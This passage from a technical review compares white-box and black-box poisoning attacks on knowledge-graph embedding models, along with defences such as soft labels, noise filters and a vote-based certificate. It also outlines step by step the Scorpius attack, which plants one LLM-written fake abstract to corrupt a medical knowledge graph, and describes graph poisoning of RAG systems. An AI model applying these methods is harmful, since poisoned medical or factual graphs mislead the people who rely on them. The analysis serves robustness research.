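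Méroué and colleagues did not test any attacks. Their 40 per cent disagreement includes queries where the model replaces one wrong answer with another, whereas every target in the attack test starts with both correct answers in first place. The figure therefore does not measure the share of targets whose answers would lose first place through retraining. In the retraining baseline of Betz and colleagues, 20 to 26 per cent of the targets' correct answers lost first place on FB15k-237, and at most 3 per cent did on WN18RR.

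Even when MRR is steady over the full test set, it may be less steady over 100 selected targets. Méroué and colleagues also combined the predictions of five trained models by voting. This made the answers more consistent but did not remove the instability, and it multiplies the compute needed for training.

### The gap between the best attacks

The value of access to the model can be expressed as a gap:

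gap = MRR after the best black-box attack − MRR after the best white-box attack

The table uses the corrected results of Betz and colleagues. The black-box figure always comes from their rule-based attack, and the white-box figure is the lowest from seven attacks: three that compare gradients, three that compare features, and the Direct attack. A positive gap means that the white-box attack did more damage.

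| Graph, edit and model | Retraining only | Best white-box attack | MRR, white-box | MRR, black-box | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WN18RR, deletion, ComplEx | 0.981 | Features, Euclidean | 0.272 | 0.278 | +0.006 |
| WN18RR, deletion, DistMult | 0.992 | Gradients, cosine | 0.237 | 0.244 | +0.007 |
| WN18RR, deletion, ConvE | 0.998 | Gradients, cosine | 0.174 | 0.175 | +0.001 |
| WN18RR, addition, ComplEx | 0.983 | Gradients, cosine | 0.887 | 0.874 | −0.013 |
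| WN18RR, addition, DistMult | 0.993 | Features, Euclidean | 0.890 | 0.876 | −0.014 |
| WN18RR, addition, ConvE | 0.999 | Gradients, cosine | 0.927 | 0.878 | −0.049 |
| FB15k-237, deletion, ComplEx | 0.853 | Gradients, cosine | 0.814 | 0.817 | +0.003 |
| FB15k-237, deletion, DistMult | 0.865 | Gradients, dot | 0.817 | 0.822 | +0.005 |
| FB15k-237, deletion, ConvE | 0.821 | Features, Euclidean | 0.777 | 0.775 | −0.002 |
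| FB15k-237, addition, ComplEx | 0.865 | Features, Euclidean | 0.845 | 0.856 | +0.011 |
| FB15k-237, addition, DistMult | 0.870 | Features, Euclidean | 0.828 | 0.843 | +0.015 |
| FB15k-237, addition, ConvE | 0.820 | Direct | 0.779 | 0.799 | +0.020 |

For deletions, the MRR after white-box and black-box attacks differs by at most 0.007. On WN18RR, both kinds of attack removed between 70 and 83 per cent of the targets' MRR, and an attacker who had never seen the model did practically as well as one who had its gradients. The gap of 0.006 for ComplEx is equivalent to two or three of the 200 correct answers dropping from first to second place. The gap for ConvE is smaller than the effect of one such drop.

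The rule-based attack was better at additions on WN18RR, and its lead of 0.049 on ConvE is the largest difference in the table. But additions were much weaker than deletions, whichever attack chose them. The best addition left ConvE with an MRR of 0.878, compared with about 0.175 for the best deletions.

On FB15k-237, most of the fall in MRR after either attack came from retraining the model. The best white-box deletions lowered ComplEx's MRR by 0.186, but retraining on unchanged data lowered it by 0.147, or 79 per cent as much. That leaves 0.039 for the white-box attack and 0.036 for the black-box attack. In Betz and colleagues' table, retraining alone sometimes did more damage than an attack, although they write that it always did less. For example, deletions chosen by the dot product of features left ComplEx with an MRR of 0.871, compared with 0.853 after retraining alone.

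White-box attacks have their clearest advantage in additions on FB15k-237. The gaps of 0.011 to 0.020 are small, but so are the attacks' overall effects. Measured from the retraining baseline, the rule-based additions reduced MRR by only 45 per cent as much as the white-box additions on ComplEx, 51 per cent as much on ConvE and 64 per cent as much on DistMult. On ConvE, random additions near the target were more effective than the rule-based ones, lowering MRR to 0.788.

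Some of this advantage may be noise. The retraining baseline involves no edits, so its results for deletions and additions should differ only by chance. For ComplEx on FB15k-237, they were 0.853 and 0.865. Two five-run averages can therefore differ by 0.012 without any attack, which is more than the 0.011 gap for ComplEx additions. The deletion gaps on FB15k-237 are also too small to tell whether white-box or black-box attacks did better.

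The gap also favours white-box attacks because it compares the best of seven white-box results with a single black-box result. A real attacker would have to pick a method before seeing the outcome, and the choice isn't obvious, since four different methods appear in the white-box column. The Direct attack was the best white-box method for ConvE additions on FB15k-237, but on WN18RR its deletions did less damage to ComplEx than random deletions near the target (MRR of 0.958 compared with 0.890).

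Gradient cosine and Euclidean feature distance each gave the best white-box result in five of the twelve rows. If the white-box attacker had always used gradient cosine, the rule-based attack would have done more damage in seven rows and would never have been more than 0.007 behind. An attacker who always compared features, by any of the three measures, would have failed against ConvE on WN18RR, where these deletions did less damage than random deletions near the target.

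Betz and colleagues count MRR and Hits@1 separately, which gives 24 comparisons, and their attack came first or second in 17 of them. They report its largest shortfall, for ConvE on FB15k-237, as 2.9 percentage points of MRR. In their table, however, the shortfall for additions is 2.9 points in Hits@1 and 2.0 points in MRR.

These results apply to attackers who make one edit per target. Betz and colleagues did not test whether access to the model helps more when attackers can make more edits.

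### Language models enter the comparison

Li and colleagues compared LLMAtKGE, their attack based on a language model, with the rule-based attack and with PLM-Attack, which compares text embeddings. They also tested two white-box attacks, the Direct attack and influence functions. The table shows MRR after deletions.

| Graph and model | Random | Direct | Influence functions | Rule-based | PLM-Attack | LLMAtKGE |
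|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WN18RR, DistMult | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| WN18RR, ComplEx | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| WN18RR, ConvE | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| WN18RR, TransE | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| FB15k-237, DistMult | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| FB15k-237, ComplEx | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
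| FB15k-237, ConvE | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| FB15k-237, TransE | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.64 |

Taken at face value, these figures show that black-box attacks are much more effective. Across deletions and additions, the best black-box attack did more damage than the best white-box attack in 12 of 16 comparisons and tied in two. For ConvE deletions on WN18RR, the gap is −0.57.

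That gap is better evidence about the white-box attacks that Li and colleagues tested than about the value of access to the model. In their study, influence functions left ConvE with an MRR of 0.86, the same as random deletions, but in the experiments of Bhardwaj and colleagues they reduced it to 0.22. Gradient cosine reduced it to 0.174 in the corrected test of Betz and colleagues, on other targets. Li and colleagues tested neither gradient similarity nor feature similarity, so their study leaves out six of the seven white-box attacks in the previous table.

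The figure of 0.86 is oddly close to the 0.87 that Bhardwaj and colleagues measured for feature cosine on ConvE. On TransE, too, the 0.59 that Li and colleagues report for influence functions is closer to the earlier result for feature cosine (0.56) than to the one for influence functions (0.71). This is possibly because Li and colleagues ran a different attack from the same code, but the targets and trained models also differ, so the published figures are not enough to identify the cause.

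The rule-based attack appears in both studies, so it can be used to estimate how LLMAtKGE compares with a stronger white-box attack. In the test of Betz and colleagues, the best white-box deletions on WN18RR left an MRR 0.001 to 0.007 lower than the rule-based deletions did. If the same differences held for the targets of Li and colleagues, the best white-box attack would have left an MRR of about 0.28 for DistMult, 0.30 for ComplEx and 0.22 for ConvE. LLMAtKGE would still be ahead, but by 0.07 to 0.09 instead of 0.57 on ConvE. This estimate is indirect, and nobody has run LLMAtKGE against gradient similarity on the same targets.

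The number of targets may also be small. To reduce randomness, Li and colleagues kept only test triples that all four models ranked first, but do not state how many remained. On WN18RR, Bhardwaj and colleagues found only 15 triples that TransE, one of the four models, ranked first in both directions. With 15 targets, a difference of 0.08 in MRR amounts to about five correct answers falling from first to second place. Li and colleagues could have had more targets, because they trained their own models and may have required first place in only one direction.

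They also don't mention repeated runs, a retraining baseline or a change to the filter set. Their FB15k-237 results suggest that they used the original test. Random deletions left their multiplicative models with an MRR between 0.62 and 0.68, which is close to the 0.62 to 0.66 that Bhardwaj and colleagues measured with the original test. With the corrected test, the range was 0.82 to 0.87. Retraining is unlikely to explain the difference, because triples that four models all rank first should keep their rank after retraining better than triples chosen with one model.

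These figures are therefore not a reliable basis for ranking the attacks on FB15k-237. LLMAtKGE left DistMult with 0.65, almost the same as random deletions, and ties such as the 0.53 for ConvE may result as much from the filter set as from the attacks. Additions on this graph are also unsafe to rank, since most results are within a few hundredths of those for random additions. The only large difference is on TransE, which LLMAtKGE left with 0.65 and random additions with 0.74, and it was not checked with repeated runs.

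The WN18RR comparisons are more trustworthy, particularly where they agree with Betz and colleagues. Rule-based deletions and influence functions again did almost equal damage to DistMult, at 0.29 and 0.30, and to ComplEx, at 0.31 and 0.29. Rule-based additions again did more damage than white-box ones on all three multiplicative models:

| WN18RR additions | Best white-box, Betz and colleagues | Rule-based, Betz and colleagues | Best white-box, Li and colleagues | Rule-based, Li and colleagues |
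|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistMult | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| ComplEx | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| ConvE | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.88 |

LLMAtKGE's lead in deletions on WN18RR is plausible but less certain. The prompt with both a worked example and entity descriptions did more damage to DistMult, ComplEx and ConvE than any other attack, so the lead does not depend on picking the best prompt for each victim. However, a black-box attack makes the same edits whichever model the owner trains. The results for the three models therefore come from nearly the same deletions on the same targets, and they provide less independent evidence than they appear to.

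For TransE, the two studies rank the attacks differently. On WN18RR, Li and colleagues found that LLMAtKGE (0.66) did less damage than influence functions (0.59), and that the rule-based attack did the most (0.54). They also found that influence functions did more damage than the Direct attack (0.63), whereas Bhardwaj and colleagues had found the reverse, with 0.54 for the Direct attack and 0.71 for influence functions. With so few targets and no results from the corrected test, the gap between white-box and black-box attacks on additive models cannot be estimated reliably.

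## Why access to the model adds little in published tests

Attackers who had the victim's embeddings and gradients chose deletions that did hardly more harm to ComplEx, DistMult and ConvE than those chosen by an attacker who had only the training graph. This has four plausible explanations, and more than one may be right. The evidence that decides a prediction may be easy to find in the graph. KGE models may mostly learn patterns that short rules also capture. White-box methods may make poor use of their access. Or one edit per target may be too few for any attacker to do much better than another.

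### A reversed triple that any attacker can find

On WN18RR, the training graph often contains the target in reverse. In an example from Betz and colleagues, the target is that "break" is a related form of "breakable", and the graph already lists "breakable" as a related form of "break". An attacker needs no gradients to find the reversed triple. Betz and colleagues noticed how common such cases were from the rules behind their own deletions.

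They attribute this to the choice of targets. Their test accepts a triple as a target only if the model ranks both its subject and its object first, which is hard for most kinds of fact. For example, (pyrexia, hypernym, symptom) states that pyrexia is a kind of symptom. Many things are symptoms, so to predict the subject, the model has to rank pyrexia above every other word that the graph doesn't already list as a symptom. Relations like this, with many answers in one direction, dominate WN18RR, as Memariani and colleagues show in *Mind The Margins*. A reversed triple answers both queries, so targets that have one are more likely to be selected.

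Betz and colleagues write that "many" targets follow from their reverse but don't give a number. The explanation also covers only WN18RR, because their FB15k-237 examples rely on other kinds of evidence. To test it, researchers could run the same attacks on a sample of 100 WN18RR targets whose reverse is missing from the training graph. If the reversed triple explains why the two kinds of attack perform equally well, white-box attacks should outperform black-box attacks on these targets.

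Small neighbourhoods could also make the attacks look alike. An average WN18RR entity has about four training triples, so attackers have few deletions to choose from. Most of those deletions are nearly harmless, though. Deleting a random neighbour of each target left ComplEx with an MRR of 0.890, compared with 0.981 after retraining alone and 0.278 after rule-based deletions.

A typical target appears to have one decisive neighbouring triple. Measured from the retraining baseline, random deletions did 13 per cent as much damage as rule-based ones on ComplEx, 12 per cent on ConvE and 10 per cent on DistMult. Random deletion would produce these results if it hit the decisive triple once in every eight to ten attempts. Two average entities, with about four triples each, have roughly eight between them, which is consistent with that rate, although the entities in the targets may not be average.

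With so few candidates, the decisive triple is easier to find, but an attacker can still miss it. White-box deletions chosen by the dot product of features left ComplEx with an MRR of 0.928, doing less damage than random deletions. Two methods that chose independently and at random from eight candidates would agree only one time in eight, so the small number of candidates doesn't fully explain why the best white-box attacks and the rule-based attack match so closely. Another reason may be that both can detect a reversed triple.

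### What rules and embeddings have in common

The rule-based attack assumes that a KGE model's vectors encode statistical regularities of the graph that short rules can also express. If this is true in general, the two kinds of attack should do similar damage even where no reversed triple exists. In support, Betz and colleagues cite an earlier paper of their own, *Why a Naive Way to Combine Symbolic and Latent Knowledge Base Completion* (Meilicke, Betz and Stuckenschmidt, 2021). As they summarise it, the paper argues that KGE models do not go beyond what the rule language can express.

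CRIAGE, a white-box method, provides independent evidence. Pezeshkpour and colleagues examined the triples it selected for deletion from YAGO3-10 and found recognisable rules, in the form of two-step patterns that occurred around the targets more than 90 per cent of the time. For example, CRIAGE attacked the prediction that someone has a certain child by deleting the triple stating that the person's spouse has that child. The rules found for DistMult included all four that the model's inventors had extracted from its embeddings by another method. AnyBURL can learn rules of the same two-step form from the graph alone.

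The two models relied on partly different rules, however. Pezeshkpour and colleagues list four rules that DistMult and ConvE share and four more for each model alone. To predict where a place is located, DistMult often combined a location with a "has capital" triple, while ConvE incorrectly used "has neighbour". A black-box attacker doesn't know which model the owner trains, so these differences should give a white-box attacker an advantage. The analysis also covered only two-step patterns, so it could not have found evidence of any other form.

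Accuracy comparisons are a weaker guide, because two methods can be equally accurate and still get different questions right. *A Comparative Study of Distributional and Symbolic Paradigms for Relational Learning* (2018) found that rule-based methods fell behind embeddings at completing knowledge graphs. The rules learned by one program, TILDE, used only a small part of the available relations, whereas embeddings use everything in the graph by design. Later rule-based methods closed much of this gap. Ott, Meilicke and Samwald (2021) report in *SAFRAN* that their method outperformed several established embedding models on FB15k-237 and WN18RR.

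Meilicke and colleagues combined the output of rules and embeddings, and the combination improved the results for every model and dataset they tried. This is good evidence that each approach captures something the other misses. An older survey, *A Review of Relational Machine Learning for Knowledge Graphs* (2015), also describes the two approaches as often complementary, with embeddings well suited to global patterns and methods based on paths and neighbours well suited to local ones.

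Both findings are compatible with a small gap between white-box and black-box attacks. Combining rules with embeddings helps on questions that one of them gets wrong, but attack tests include only targets that the KGE model gets right. Rules and embeddings could agree on nearly all of those targets and still differ elsewhere.

A direct test would use targets that the model ranks first but that no short rule can derive, so the rule-based attacker would have to delete a neighbour at random. If white-box attacks still did substantial damage, the model must have learned something that the rules miss. Targets with a supporting rule but no reversed triple would distinguish between the two explanations discussed so far. On these targets, the gap between white-box and rule-based attacks should widen if reversed triples are the cause, and stay small if models encode rules in general.

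### Estimates of something other than the final rank

Access to the model might be valuable even though current attacks gain little from it. None of the white-box attacks that Betz and colleagues tested retrains the model to measure a deletion's effect. Lonardi and colleagues describe the methods in this field as proxies for retraining, and a proxy can fail in several ways.

One problem is that gradient and influence methods estimate a change in a score or loss, while the test measures a change in rank. Suppose the target scores 5.0 and its closest competitor 4.9. One deletion would lower the target to 4.5 and the competitor to 4.3, and another would lower only the target, to 4.8. An attacker who looks for the largest fall in the target's score picks the first deletion, which leaves the target in first place, although the other would have moved it to second.

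Scores can change during training without a matching change in ranks. When Lonardi and colleagues trained ComplEx on FB15k-237 with the settings recommended for Kelpie, the loss on the validation triples rose during training, but the model still reached a test MRR of 0.365. With new settings, the validation loss fell as it should, but the MRR was lower, at 0.311. They explain that ranks turn differences in score into whole steps, so a large change in scores may not affect the ranking.

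The second problem is that the attacker analyses one trained model, and the owner then trains another from a new random start. Some of what the attacker learns from the gradients comes from the graph and will apply to the new model, but the rest depends on the first model's starting values and will not. An attacker without access to the model can hope to learn the lasting part from the graph alone, so retraining removes much of the advantage of seeing the victim's parameters. This limitation would not apply if the owner did not retrain the model.

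Pezeshkpour and colleagues' leave-one-out test is the main evidence that the estimates aren't to blame, because those that used the Hessian ordered the deletions almost exactly as retraining did. But the test compared scores, not ranks, on two small and dense graphs. Pezeshkpour and colleagues don't state where each retraining started. If it started from already trained parameters, as Lawrence and colleagues report, the test left out the effect of starting from new ones. A correlation across all candidates also doesn't show how often the method found the most harmful deletion.

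To isolate the effect of retraining from scratch, researchers could retrain the victim model in two ways after the same edits, once from its existing parameters and once from random ones. If white-box attacks outperform black-box attacks only when retraining starts from the existing parameters, they exploit something specific to one trained model. Researchers could also average the gradient estimates over several models trained with different seeds. If averaging made the deletions more harmful, the original estimates had reflected random features of a single training run.

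### One edit against several supports

On FB15k-237, neither white-box nor black-box attacks did much more damage than retraining on unchanged data. Betz and colleagues attribute this to the number of facts that support each target. For example, Miyuki Sawashiro's Japanese nationality can be inferred from other facts besides her birthplace, and they found many other targets with several strong pieces of evidence.

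A single deletion achieves little when several rules predict the same answer, because AnyBURL normally gives that answer the confidence of the strongest rule. Suppose that Sawashiro's birthplace supports Japan with a confidence of 0.76 and her home with 0.70. If an attacker deletes her birthplace, Japan's score falls only to 0.70, and it stays in first place unless another country scores higher. If a white-box attacker deletes her home instead, Japan's score stays at 0.76. The results look the same whether or not one attacker understands the model better.

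Lonardi and colleagues give some idea of how a larger deletion budget would change the results. They attacked 50 object predictions that ComplEx ranked first on FB15k-237. Kelpie, which partly retrains the model, could delete up to four triples per target, while the other methods could delete one.

| Method | Deletions per target | MRR afterwards | Still ranked first (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kelpie, up to four deletions | 3.9 | 0.821 | 72 |
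| Kelpie, one deletion | 1 | 0.882 | 78 |
| Direct attack | 1 | 0.890 | 80 |
| Rule-based attack | 1 | 0.927 | 86 |
| CRIAGE | 1 | 0.973 | 96 |

Kelpie did about 50 per cent more damage when it could make more deletions. Even so, 72 per cent of the targets stayed in first place, and many of them did not change rank under any method. One would expect this if most of these facts have more supports than the attacker can remove.

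The table is also evidence that access to the model can help. With one deletion each, Kelpie and the Direct attack did more damage than the rule-based attack, whereas Betz and colleagues found almost no difference on the same graph and type of model. Kelpie's lead of 0.045 over the rule-based attack is larger than any white-box lead in Betz and colleagues' comparison. But it is based on only 50 targets and amounts to four more of them losing first place. Lonardi and colleagues include no retraining baseline, although the result for CRIAGE suggests that retraining alone displaced few of the targets in their test.

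A small budget cannot explain why the best white-box and black-box attacks performed almost equally well on WN18RR. One deletion per target removed most of the MRR there, so one attack could have outperformed another by a wide margin. The small budget is a better explanation for the results on FB15k-237.

A simple test would give every attacker one, two, four and then eight deletions per target. The rule-based attacker can already make several deletions by hiding each deleted triple and searching again, and the white-box attacker can use Kelpie or recompute the gradients after each deletion. If a prediction has several supports, it should hold until the attacker has removed nearly all of them and then fail quickly. An attacker who understood the model better would reach that point with fewer deletions, so any benefit of access should appear at intermediate numbers of deletions.

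### The best possible deletion

All the published comparisons measure attacks against each other, so they show that existing white-box attacks have only a small lead, but not that the best possible white-box attack would. Suppose a white-box and a black-box attack both reduce MRR to 0.82. If the most harmful deletions would reduce it to 0.80, both attacks are close to optimal, and access to the model can add little. If the most harmful deletions would reduce it to 0.50, both attacks miss most of the possible damage, and a better method might use the model's parameters to find more harmful deletions.

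Deleting each training triple in turn and retraining the model each time would tell these cases apart. This would take far too long on a large graph but is feasible on Nations, which has 1,592 training triples. Five retrainings per deletion, the number Betz and colleagues used for their averages, make 7,960 runs, which would take about 22 hours at ten seconds each. Memariani and colleagues ran 5,082 experiments for *Mind The Margins*, most of them on larger graphs.

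The number of runs doesn't depend on the number of targets, because each retrained model provides new ranks for all of the roughly 200 test triples. Researchers could then look up the most harmful deletion for each target and compare it with the ones existing attacks choose. They could also check the usual restriction to triples that share an entity with the target. Lonardi and colleagues argue that searching further out in the graph may find smaller sets of triples that are just as effective.

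Of the attack studies described above, Pezeshkpour and colleagues' comes closest to this test. However, their leave-one-out test on Nations covered only ten targets, and only candidates that shared the target's object. They used the results to check their estimates of the score and did not report how far the best deletion would have lowered the target's rank. They also had no black-box attack for comparison.

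Chance would exaggerate the best result from so many runs. If a target's average reciprocal rank over five runs has a standard error of 0.1, the best-looking of 1,592 harmless deletions would appear to lower it by more than 0.3. The first 7,960 runs can therefore only produce a shortlist for each target. Researchers would have to retrain the model on the shortlisted deletions with new seeds and measure the damage from those runs alone.

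Nations is also unusual in that its entities have an average of 227 training triples each. Most facts therefore probably have many supporting triples, and deleting any one of them may do little. WN18RR would be a better place to look for decisive triples, and the search there may take less computation than it seems. The standard test already makes the edits for 100 targets together, so researchers could delete one neighbouring triple of every target in each run, choosing a different one each time. If the largest neighbourhood had 60 triples, repeating the search five times would take 300 runs.

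Running the search on several types of model would give an upper bound on how much access to the victim model can help. The search needs only the graph and a training recipe, so an attacker could run it on a surrogate. Suppose that the best deletion for DistMult lowers a target's reciprocal rank on DistMult by 0.60, and that the best deletion for ConvE lowers it on DistMult by 0.55. An attacker who wrongly assumed that the victim was ConvE would then lose only 0.05, so access to DistMult's parameters could add at most 0.05 for a single deletion on that target.

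## What the comparison means for testing robustness

Testers usually treat white-box attacks as the worst case, because an attacker who has the model's parameters can ignore them and do everything a black-box attacker can, such as choosing edits from the graph alone. The best possible white-box attack therefore does at least as much damage as the best possible black-box attack.

This holds for the best attack of each kind, but researchers can only test the attacks they have built. Suppose a gradient attack reduces MRR to 0.80 and a rule-based attack reduces it to 0.70 on the same targets. A white-box attacker could also use the rules, so the worst-case MRR is 0.70 or lower, and the gradient attack alone overstates the model's robustness. Similarly, a tester who had run only the feature-similarity attack would have called ConvE robust on WN18RR, although gradient-based deletions ruined most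 of the same predictions.

### A warning from image classification

In image research, when a black-box attack beats a white-box one, the white-box attack is usually faulty. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences whose inventors claimed security against white-box attackers. Seven relied on making the gradients useless, for example by adding a processing step that has no useful derivative. Gradient attacks then failed, although images that fooled the classifier still existed. The researchers worked around this, for example by replacing such a step with a smooth approximation, and broke six of the seven defences completely and the other partially.

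They list several signs of this problem, including a black-box attack that does better than a white-box attack, and a gradient attack that sometimes fails even when the attacker may change the image without limit. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) turned these signs into advice for testers in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, recommending attacks that need no gradients and attacks designed for the particular defence under test.

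The warning only partly applies to knowledge graphs. An attacker who alters an image computes gradients for the same classifier that will receive the image, and can check immediately whether the change worked. An attacker who edits a knowledge graph computes gradients for a model that the owner will replace, so a correct gradient can lead to a poor choice of triple even if no defence interferes with the gradient. When a black-box attack beats a white-box one, the result is therefore weaker evidence of a fault than it is in image research, but it still proves that the white-box result was not the worst case.

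But faults do occur, and testers can find them by adapting checks from image research. An attack that does no better than random deletions near the target needs an explanation. Testers can also raise the budget until the attacker deletes every training triple that contains either entity in a target triple. The model then has no facts about these entities, so the MRR on the targets should fall close to zero. If it doesn't, the edits may not be reaching the training run.

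### Hiding the model and hiding the graph

Hiding the model protects little if the training graph is public and editable. Keeping the parameters secret and returning answers without scores prevents attacks that need the parameters or scores, but the rule-based attack of Betz and colleagues uses neither. That attack also ruined most of the WN18RR predictions of all three types of model tested, so keeping the type of model secret wouldn't have helped much. Hiding the graph would protect more, because even a white-box attacker has to know which triples exist before deleting them.

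Some graphs are open enough for such attacks. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Safety*, studied systems in which a language model answers questions using triples retrieved from a graph. Their attacker can read and edit the graph but can't see the system's components or its answers. They consider this realistic because the public can edit graphs such as Wikidata. For more than 90 per cent of the attacked questions, the system retrieved at least one of the attacker's false triples. These systems are not KGE models, so the figure doesn't show how much such edits would harm link prediction.

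Zhao and colleagues allow the attacker only to add triples, arguing that many graphs require extra permissions for changing or deleting them. This overstates the restrictions on Wikidata, where ordinary users can remove individual statements from most entries. Where deletion is restricted, published results for deletions overestimate the danger, because single additions did much less damage. An attacker who makes more additions can still do serious harm, as the symmetry attack did on WN18RR with two additions per target.

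People do make malicious edits to knowledge bases. *Towards Vandalism Detection in Knowledge Bases* (Heindorf, Potthast and colleagues, 2015) found more than 100,000 cases of vandalism among Wikidata's 24 million manual edits, or about 0.4 per cent. Of these, 58 per cent affected text such as names and descriptions, and the rest affected structured content such as triples. The count relies on edits that other users reversed, so it is evidence that reviewers catch vandalism, but it doesn't measure how many harmful edits they missed. An attacker who picks a plausible triple is harder to catch than a vandal who writes nonsense.

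### One false abstract among 3.8 million papers

An attacker may be able to corrupt a knowledge graph without permission to edit it. In *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models* (2024), Yang, Xu and colleagues call direct editing "impractical" in the real world and instead attack the documents from which software builds the graph. Their graph links about 60,000 drugs, diseases and genes, using relations extracted from 3,818,528 medical papers. The attacker wants a chosen drug to rank highly for relevance to a chosen disease.

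They first tested each step separately. Adding one link between the drug and the disease raised the share of drugs in the top ten from 1.9 to 64.3 per cent, across DistMult, ConvE and ComplEx. This task is easier than attacking benchmark graphs, where predicting a triple the attacker added doesn't count as a success. In the medical test, the model could rank the drug highly just by memorising the new link.

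The researchers next tested whether a false abstract could add a link to the graph. They took real abstracts, replaced the drug and disease with an unconnected pair, and ran four relation-extraction programs on the altered abstracts. The programs extracted the false link for at least 30 per cent of the pairs, and still did so for at least 20 per cent after the researchers randomly replaced 60 per cent of the words.

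Their full attack, Scorpius, combines the two steps:

1. It chooses a link that is missing from the graph, weighing how much the link would help the drug against how likely a defender is to notice it. The link doesn't have to join the drug to the disease directly.
2. It finds a real sentence that expresses the same kind of relation and puts the new names into it.
3. ChatGPT writes an abstract around the sentence.
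4. BioBART, a language model trained on biomedical text, rewrites parts of the abstract, which makes it harder to recognise as ChatGPT's work.

One such abstract moved 71.3 per cent of drug–disease pairs from the top 1,000 into the top ten. The researchers simulated the attack by mixing the abstract into a stored collection. A real attacker would also have to publish the paper somewhere the graph's builders collect from. Preprint servers make this easier, and a graph built from preprints was more vulnerable than one of the same size built from peer-reviewed papers. Larger graphs with more types of entity were more resistant.

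### Reviewed edits and partial views

The attack on medical papers is also evidence that review can help. When Yang and colleagues filtered suspicious links with a strict threshold, Scorpius became much less effective. However, the strict filter also discarded many real links, which would make the model's predictions worse even when nobody attacks. A second filter, which used GPT-4 to judge the papers, worked badly. Even at its strict setting, 78.2 per cent of the malicious papers passed.

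Deletions are harder for reviewers to spot than additions, because reviewers must notice that a true fact is missing and the training graph contains no suspicious triple to inspect. An owner who keeps an edit history can list all removals.

An attacker may also see only part of the graph. A bank's graph of customers and transactions is unlikely to be public, and a company that trains on Wikidata may add private data. The rule-based attack would then miss evidence in the private part, and so would a white-box attacker who chose edits from the public part. None of the comparisons above limits how much of the graph the attacker can see. Researchers could hide 25, 50 and 75 per cent of the training triples from the attacker and measure how quickly the damage falls.

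Hiding triples might protect less than these percentages suggest. An attacker who knows that "derivationally related form" is a symmetric relation can guess that the reversed triple exists without seeing it. The attacker would still need permission to delete that triple, and couldn't delete it if it were private.

### Soft labels and noise filters

Defences have received far less attention than attacks. In their survey, Sharma and colleagues found only one defence designed against adversarial attacks on KGE models. It trains the model on difficult false triples that a second network generates, and compares models trained on different parts of the graph to find suspicious additions. Most other methods they describe deal with accidental noise and were tested on it.

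Soft labels are a recent example. Ordinary labels of 1 and 0 teach the model to be fully confident in every recorded triple, including false ones. Label smoothing uses less extreme values, such as 0.95 and 0.05, and label relaxation allows any label within a range. Adaptive versions increase the uncertainty in the labels during training when the model appears overconfident.

Memariani, Röder and colleagues (2025), in *Link Prediction Under Non-targeted Attacks*, compared seven soft-label methods with ordinary labels on six models and five graphs, with random noise at ratios from 0 to 0.64. They ran 8,760 experiments and found significant improvements in 41 of 48 groups. They describe the groups as eight noise ratios on five graphs, which would make 40, whereas eight ratios and six models would make 48. A group also appears to count as improved if any of the seven methods beat ordinary labels,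 which is more likely than a single method chosen in advance doing so.

Random noise is a weak test of a defence against attackers. Soft labels reduce the influence of a false triple, but they can't replace a true one that an attacker has deleted. A better test would repeat the rule-based and gradient attacks on models trained with soft labels. This test would be easy to run, because a white-box attacker who knew about the defence would only have to use the same labels when computing gradients. Memariani and colleagues leave more structured errors, such as systematic mistakes in information extraction, to future work.

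Noise filters have the same limitation with deletions, and attackers can also exploit the filters' criteria. CKRL gives each triple a confidence value and reduces the influence of triples with low values. A triple gets a high value if it fits the model's current vectors and if other paths in the graph connect its two entities in a typical way. An attacker could add such a path along with the false triple. TransT checks whether the entity types suit the relation. This could catch the absurd triples that CRIAGE adds, but probably not a false birthplace that is a real city.

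In their survey, Sharma and colleagues conclude that confidence scores work poorly under adversarial noise. They also describe an ensemble method that trains models on random parts of the graph and combines their predictions. It outperformed single models when its inventors added noise, but the survey rates its effect against attackers as limited.

Scorpius comes closest to accounting for the defence, because it searches for links that a filter is likely to accept. RATA, a reinforcement-learning attack by Banerjee and colleagues, similarly favours triples that the model scores as plausible. Both were designed to avoid detection in general, but neither was tested against the noise filters that the survey describes.

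### A certificate based on votes

A certificate is a mathematical guarantee that no attack within a given budget can change a prediction. If it is correct, there is no need to test every such attack. *The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, 2026), a doctoral thesis at the University of Hong Kong, presents a certificate for KGE models. The model's owner creates 100 random subgraphs, keeping each training triple with probability p, and trains a model on each one. For a given query, each model votes for its ten highest-ranked entities, and the entity with the most votes becomes the prediction.

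Let p_A be the share of the models that vote for the winner. Guo claims that the prediction cannot change if the attacker makes at most Δ* edits, where

Δ* = ⌊ ln(p_A / (1 − p_A)) / (2 |ln(1 − p)|) ⌋

and the brackets mean rounding down. With p = 0.7 and 92 votes, the calculation is 2.44/2.41 = 1.01, so the certificate covers one edit. The table gives the result for other values.

| Votes out of 100 | p = 0.7 | p = 0.8 | p = 0.9 |
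|---|---|---|---|
| 71 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 92 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 97 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 99 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The certificate therefore covers very little even if the formula is correct. RotatE, which had the most stable rankings of the three models tested, averaged 71 of 100 votes. Guo acknowledges that the certificate guarantees nothing below about 92 votes at p = 0.7, but claims in the appendix that the defence tolerates 5 to 15 edits. Tolerating five edits at p = 0.7 would require a true vote share above 99.999 per cent, which 100 votes are far too few to establish.

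The guarantee also fails for additions, because adding one triple can change a prediction that the formula certifies against one edit. At p = 0.7, the added triple will be in about 70 of the 100 subgraphs. If it changes the result in all of them, the original answer keeps only about 28 of its 92 votes, and the attacker's answer can receive about 70.

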